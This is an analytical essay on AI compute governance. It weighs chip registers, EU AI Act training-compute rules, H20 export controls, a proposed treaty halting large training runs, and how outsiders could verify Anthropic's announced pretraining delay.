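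The 2023 executive order showed that a rule requiring owners to report large clusters can be based on capacity alone. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, drafted a treaty with a fuller register. Each country would list the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above a size limit, along with serial numbers where available and the links between chips. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. None of these entries would change if a hall switched from serving customers to training at night.

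Wrongly labeling a site as training or inference does no harm in a register unless lawmakers make registration depend on the label, for instance by exempting inference sites. Under that exemption, Colossus 1 could have left the register after Anthropic leased it, even though its chips could still have performed $10^{26}$ operations in about 15 days.

Undetected sites are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect finding those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult.

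### Duties that depend on one model's training

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models that pose systemic risk, and presumes that a model does so if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer's records matter far more here than any fact about a site, because a model may be trained on several clusters on different continents and each cluster may work on many models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects an estimate of the training compute before the main pretraining run starts, when an inspector would have nothing to observe.

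The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what belongs in the total. They aren't binding on developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their two definitions roughly match the two ways of classifying reinforcement learning, by operation and by purpose. For models without systemic risk, training compute means only the operations that directly contribute to weight updates. To decide whether a model crosses $10^{25}$, the Commission uses a cumulative total, which as a general rule includes all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities.

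The cumulative total includes the computing used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the computing for all 100. The total excludes public synthetic data, evaluations, failed experiments that only taught the staff something, and the training of a separate reward model to score answers.

The Commission never mentions rollouts, but they fit its description of private synthetic data, since a model generates them and the developer then trains on them. On that reading, the computing used to generate rollouts counts wherever the chips are, even if the rollouts are later discarded. Running a reward model to score them probably counts too, because the Commission excludes only the computing used to train the reward model.

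Suppose pretraining takes $7 \times 10^{24}$ operations and reinforcement learning updates take another $2.4 \times 10^{24}$. If the developer discards half of its rollouts, generation takes $4N$ operations for every $6N$ used for updates, so generation takes $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ in total.

$$\text{updates only: } 7.0 + 2.4 = 9.4 \qquad \text{cumulative: } 7.0 + 2.4 + 1.6 = 11.0 \qquad (\times 10^{24})$$

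Counting the rollouts puts this model over the threshold. However, the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent, and the two totals differ by less than that. Counting rollouts would matter much more for a model like INTELLECT-2, whose reinforcement learning used about 4.5 times as much computing for inference as for training.

Customer sessions are harder to classify. Cursor trains on text that its model wrote for users, and this text is also private and machine-made. Read literally, the rule on synthetic data could add the computing used to serve those users to the model's training total. The AI Act's preamble suggests otherwise, since it refers to activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". But the Commission also treats later versions from the same developer as one model and expects the developer to keep tracking its computing after release. The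 guidelines don't resolve whether the computing used in customer sessions counts as training.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A complete record of the computing at the company's site may therefore not be enough to tell whether it has those duties, because an inspector would also need the original model's training compute from its developer.

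A wrong site label could lead a regulator to overlook rollouts generated at a serving site, but false or incomplete records are a greater risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. A regulator can use a developer's computing capacity to identify impossible claims and to confirm that a small developer's whole fleet couldn't have reached the threshold, but capacity can't rule out a company with hundreds of thousands of chips.

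### Export controls and the H20

Some US export control tests depend on what a chip can do, and others on what someone will do with it. The history of Nvidia's H20 shows that expected use is an unreliable way to judge a chip. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the United States tightened its performance limits in October 2023. The chip has about 15 percent of an H100's 16-bit arithmetic rate but about 20 percent more memory bandwidth, so it was better suited to inference than to training.

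In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The US government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July, Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would grant the licenses, and US officials linked that decision to trade talks.

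None of these decisions required evidence about what any Chinese data center was doing. The April requirement was still a capacity rule, but it was based on different features of the chip. There were good reasons not to rely on the inference label. At 35 percent utilization, 100,000 H20s could perform $10^{25}$ operations in about 22 days. Fast memory also helps generate rollouts, which is often the slowest part of reinforcement learning.

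Scher and colleagues' treaty deals with chips like the H20 by setting one limit on arithmetic and another on memory, each equal to the total for 16 H100s. It would take 107 H20s to exceed the arithmetic limit, but only 14 to exceed the memory limit. A government that wanted to restrict only training might find the memory limit too broad, but one that also worried about military or economic uses of inference might not.

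The second test appears in the *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Under the statement, a company that supplies advanced chips to a cloud provider may need a license if it knows that the provider will train models for customers headquartered in China or certain other countries, and that the models are for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

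BIS counts a change in end use as a transfer, so the rule can apply to chips that never leave the building. A foreign data center that had only run inference might need a license on the day it began training a model for a new customer. Applying the rule requires knowing who the customer is, where it is headquartered and what the model is for. Labeling the site as training or inference doesn't provide this information, and even a perfect workload classifier would show only whether the chips were being used for training.

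Whether rollouts count as training is also unclear here. BIS describes training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while using optimization algorithms to evaluate its outputs and improve its performance. A data center that only generates rollouts may not fit this description. But the part of the statement about Americans who provide support or services is broader, covering activity that "may assist" training.

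The statement also warns exporters not to "self-blind", or deliberately avoid learning what a customer is doing. The law firm Miller & Chevalier argues that the statement puts cloud providers on notice, which may allow BIS to treat them as having known about a violation in some cases. BIS didn't order providers to monitor every job, but they now have a reason to examine their customers' work more closely, which would reduce privacy somewhat.

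BIS used power capacity to decide where suppliers should ask more questions. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, from the law firm Wiley, describes companion guidance that recommends extra review of data centers able to run at least 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* quotes the explanation that such sites could support large numbers of chips for training on behalf of countries of concern. Ten megawatts can power about 7,100 accelerators at 1.4 kilowatts each. At the rates used for Colossus 1, they could perform $10^{25}$ operations in about 46 days.

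### A halt on training that still allows serving

A rule that bans large training runs but lets people keep using existing models needs evidence of how chips are used, because the same chips can do both. Scher and colleagues would combine chip declarations with monitoring. Their proposed treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval for those above $10^{22}$. Further training of models that existed before the treaty took effect would be capped at $10^{23}$ operations. The treaty's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

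Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a declared facility. Large data centers could stay in place under their existing owners. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s would need about a week to reach $10^{22}$ operations but two years to reach $10^{24}$, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization. An undeclared cluster below the limit would therefore be too slow to be much use for a banned run.

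At the declared facilities, inspectors could use cameras, power and network measurements, and operators' declarations of the computing jobs they run. They could also rerun some jobs to check those declarations. If these methods didn't provide enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off.

Switching off by default makes uncertainty harder to exploit, but it could be very expensive. If a classifier had a 2 percent false-alarm rate and inspectors closed a hall whenever it flagged training, they would wrongly close about one serving hall in fifty in each round of readings. They would need further checks before acting on a flag. Scher and colleagues suggest closer monitoring of large data centers that used to train frontier models. An outdated label would then waste some effort but wouldn't by itself shut down a service or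 clear a violator.

A developer could use reinforcement learning to get around the monitoring. A declared serving hall could generate rollouts for a hidden cluster that updates the weights, and a classifier would correctly classify the hall's work as inference. The treaty also allows inspectors to restrict the network, which may work better. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a group of 128 chips serving text needs only about 85 kilobytes of incoming data per second. Cursor's distant clusters received roughly 50 gigabytes of changed weights at each training step, which would take almost seven days at 85 kilobytes per second.

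A developer could reduce the delay by training only a small set of added weights, which would make each delivery much smaller. Inspectors could respond by checking whether the weights in a serving hall changed, since an existing model has little need for frequent updates during a halt. They would need a way to do this without copying the weights.

The treaty is also based on the assumption that running existing models is fairly safe. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues didn't think existing models were obviously capable enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) through inference. That assumption is weaker now. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took about 12 percent of its research and development computing during one week in July 2026. A halt that began today would leave such models running, so inspectors enforcing the treaty's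 separate ban on some AI research might need to know what the models were working on, not just that a facility was used for inference. Scher and colleagues consider such research much harder to verify than the creation of a new model.

### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Anthropic recently put a much smaller restriction on itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and its models' alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. Smaller-scale research continues. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company's current models remain available and more than 100 technical employees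 are moving to other projects, including alignment work.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's announcement of the pause. An outsider could confirm very little of it from Anthropic's sites, because the chips intended for the new model can do other work in the meantime. One commenter asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time and computing on post-training instead. An outsider couldn't tell from a satellite image or a monthly electricity bill, since the sites would be busy either way.

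The delay could involve a lot of computing. Anthropic hasn't said how many chips it had set aside, but a site the size of Colossus 1 could perform about $2.8 \times 10^{26}$ operations in six weeks at 35 percent utilization. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. How much the delay slows Anthropic therefore depends partly on what it uses the chips for instead.

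Smaller experiments make the delay harder to confirm, even with good sensors. A tenth of Colossus 1's chips could finish a pretraining experiment of $10^{24}$ operations in about 36 hours. The first 36 hours of a frontier run on the same chips could look identical. An observer would have to wait to see whether the job continued, and also rule out a larger run spread over several sites.

The best outside evidence would be high-frequency power readings from every large site Anthropic uses, with no sign of a long, synchronized job. But operators can smooth their power use, and Anthropic rents computing from several companies. Anthropic also announced the delay after the delay had begun, so outsiders had little reason to record a baseline in October.

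People with access to the company could learn much more. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators could read the training plans, compare them with job records and interview the engineers. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post expected someone to blow the whistle if the company used the announcement as cover for racing ahead.

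The records would have to be nearly complete. If evaluators could account for 95 percent of the chip-hours at a site with 220,000 accelerators, the remaining 5 percent could still perform $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations in six weeks. In a fleet of two million accelerators, the unexplained 5 percent could perform about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ in the same period. A larger company could therefore hide a large run in a smaller percentage of its chip-hours.

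### Registering capacity and checking use at large sites

To verify a limit on training, Scher and Thiergart propose that governments first locate the chips, then exclude facilities that can't support a large training run, and finally check what the remaining facilities are used for. As a general policy, this means registering capacity everywhere but seeking evidence of use only above a size threshold, so that the expensive checks are limited to facilities where a violation is physically possible.

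The size limit depends on which training run the rule is meant to prevent. The table assumes $10^{15}$ operations per second and 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, with 35 percent utilization.

| Training run to prevent | Accelerators needed to finish in 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 370 | 0.5 MW |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,700 | 5 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations | 37,000 | 51 MW |

The burden of inspection depends heavily on the limit. At about $30 million per megawatt, a 51-megawatt site costs roughly $1.5 billion, and its owner could afford to host inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that US regulators already keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. But their own limit of 16 H100s covers equipment that cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university department might own. They would move some of these small clusters into larger monitored facilities and let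 the owners use them remotely. That would leave fewer sites to inspect, but the owners would lose physical control of their machines.

A high limit gives operators a reason to split their work across sites. Under a rule against runs of $10^{26}$ operations, eight sites with 5,000 accelerators each would all escape the use check. Together they could perform such a run in about 83 days if the connections between them didn't slow it down. Reinforcement learning would be easier to split than pretraining. With INTELLECT-3's proportions, only about 11,000 of the 40,000 accelerators would have to update weights, and the rest could generate rollouts elsewhere.

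Regulators can respond by applying the limit to everything one operator or customer controls, across all sites and providers. They could also inspect some of the smaller sites at random. If they visited 10 percent of them each quarter, the chance of reaching at least one of the eight would be

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$$

Visiting the right site wouldn't guarantee detection, especially if the site only generated rollouts. Regulators would also have to lower the limit as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates sixfold. Even at the threefold rate, a limit of 37,000 accelerators would have to fall to about 12,000 after one year and 4,000 after two.

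Even a register reduces privacy, because it reveals to rivals where a country's or company's computing is. Scher and colleagues partly intend this, since they want other countries to be able to disable the chips if a government breaks their proposed treaty. Evidence of use can reveal much more, including customers' identities, research plans and code. The treaty would forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a facility during monitored training runs. At sensitive sites, such as military data centers, it would also allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries might see this exception as unfair. The exception would also weaken inspection at the sites where a government could most easily hide a run.

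Chips that counted their own operations and reported only a total could reduce the need for this access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Until then, checking what a site is used for with much confidence requires letting people into data centers or trusting the operator's software.

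For a halt on large training runs, the combined approach is still better than relying on capacity or site labels alone. Most small owners would have to do little more than fill in a registration form, and a month of unexplained computing matters most at the largest sites. But the approach would be excessive for a simple reporting rule. It also wouldn't replace the developer's records under the AI Act or help an exporter find out who a model is for.

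| Rule | What someone must know | Is capacity enough? | Error if the site label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting large clusters | Number and type of chips, links and location | Yes | None, unless the rule exempts inference sites |
| Duties based on one model's training | All operations that count toward that model | Only to clear small developers | The total may omit rollouts made at serving sites |
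| Export limits on chip performance | The chip's specifications | Yes | None |
| Export rules based on use | The customer, the job and the model's purpose | No, but size shows where to ask | A supplier misses a risky customer or refuses a lawful one |
| Halt on training that allows serving | Whether chips are helping to train a model, and how large the run is | Only to exclude small sites | Inspectors miss a banned run or interrupt lawful serving |
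| Delay in pretraining one model | Which jobs belong to that model | No | Outsiders wrongly confirm or dispute the delay |
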